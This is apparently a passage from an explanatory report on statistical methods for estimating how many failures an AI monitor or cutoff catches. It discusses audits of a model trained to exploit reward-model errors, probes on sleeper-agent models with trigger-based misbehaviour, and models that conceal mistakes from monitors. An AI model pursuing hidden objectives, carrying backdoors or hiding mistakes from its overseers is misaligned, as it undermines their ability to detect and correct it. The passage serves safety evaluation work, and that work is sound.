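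AI researchers can train a model to misbehave and then check whether others can find the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that reward models during training, then gave it to four teams that did not know what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

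Three of the four teams succeeded, which is evidence that the hidden objective was discoverable and that access to the model's internals and training data helps. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result does not show that audits catch 75 percent of hidden objectives. A model that acquired a hidden objective by accident might be harder to audit, since its training data might not contain documents that point to the objective.

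Artificial failures can also be too easy to detect. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid, Timothy Maxwell and colleagues examined models that had been trained in an earlier study to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. Probes on the models' internal activations predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the training may have made the misbehaviour unusually visible inside the models, and left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally. A developer who used such models to estimate the share of failures a cutoff catches could get a figure that is far too high.

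Failure capture also depends on the mix of failures. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of crashes but only 20 percent of cases in which a model conceals a mistake. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure capture of 55 percent. If nine out of ten natural failures are concealed mistakes, the true figure is 27 percent. The developer decides how many of each kind to produce, so the test provides no evidence about the base rate or about which kind is more common.

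Bounds can allow for natural failures that the test does not represent. If 70 percent of natural failures resemble the artificial ones, and the monitor catches 90 percent of those, it catches between 63 and 93 percent of all natural failures, depending on how many of the other 30 percent it catches. Justifying the 70 percent is hard because it requires natural failures for comparison.

### Precursors and prior judgement

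A precursor is an event that could have become a failure but did not, such as the O-ring burns on Shuttle flights that returned safely. Precursor analysis estimates the failure rate by multiplying the rate of precursors by the chance that a precursor becomes a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this approach for events at power plants that could have damaged a reactor core.

Precursors are common enough to count, but counting them is of limited use if nobody knows the chance that one becomes a failure. Suppose 1,000 runs of a system include 40 precursors and no failures. The zero-failure formula for 40 precursors gives a 95 percent upper limit of 7.2 percent on that chance. Multiplying this by the 4 percent of runs with a precursor gives a limit of about 0.29 percent on the failure rate. Ignoring the precursors and applying the formula to all 1,000 runs gives 0.30 percent,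 so counting the precursors barely lowers the limit.

Data on precursors become valuable when other evidence limits how often precursors lead to failure. If laboratory tests show that at most 1 percent of precursors become failures, the estimated limit on the failure rate falls to 0.04 percent. That limit still covers only failures that begin with a known precursor.

Where no test is possible, experts can estimate how likely a cutoff is to catch a failure. Suppose an engineer estimates that the cutoff would catch 60 percent of failures, and is about as confident as if she had seen 10 failures, 6 of them above the cutoff. Another thousand success records would not change this estimate. If the company then recovered 10 real failures and only 3 were above the cutoff, her estimate would fall to 9 out of 20, or 45 percent. Expert judgement is therefore useful for a provisional decision, but a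 few recovered failures can correct it more than any number of additional successes.

### What each remedy can repair

Heckman's selection model and the Kaplan-Meier method also use assumptions to make up for missing outcomes, but the remedies below either add information from outside the recorded cases or show how much remains unknown. The third column lists the assumptions that the data in the second column cannot test. Every remedy also assumes that future cases will resemble those studied.

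| Remedy | Data it needs | Assumption that its data cannot test | False-stop rate | Failure capture | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering lost records | Failures and their scores from another source | Failures still missing resemble those found | Only if lost successes are recovered too | Yes | Yes, if the total number of cases is known |
| Bounds | Number of cases with unknown outcomes | None for the widest range | Range | Range | Range |
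| Random release | Outcomes of withheld cases released with known chances | The release itself did not change how cases behave | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers | Outcomes of cases assigned to them at random | They differ only in how strict they are | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Refitting a score on released cases | Scores and outcomes of released cases | Past decisions used only the score | No | No | Only for scores at which some cases were released |
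| Producing failures | Artificial failures and their scores | Natural failures have similar scores | No | Yes, for the kinds produced | No |
| Precursor analysis | Count of precursors and evidence about the final step | Failures begin with known precursors | No | No | Rough estimate |
| Prior judgement | Experts' estimates | The experts are right | Provisional estimate | Provisional estimate | Provisional estimate |
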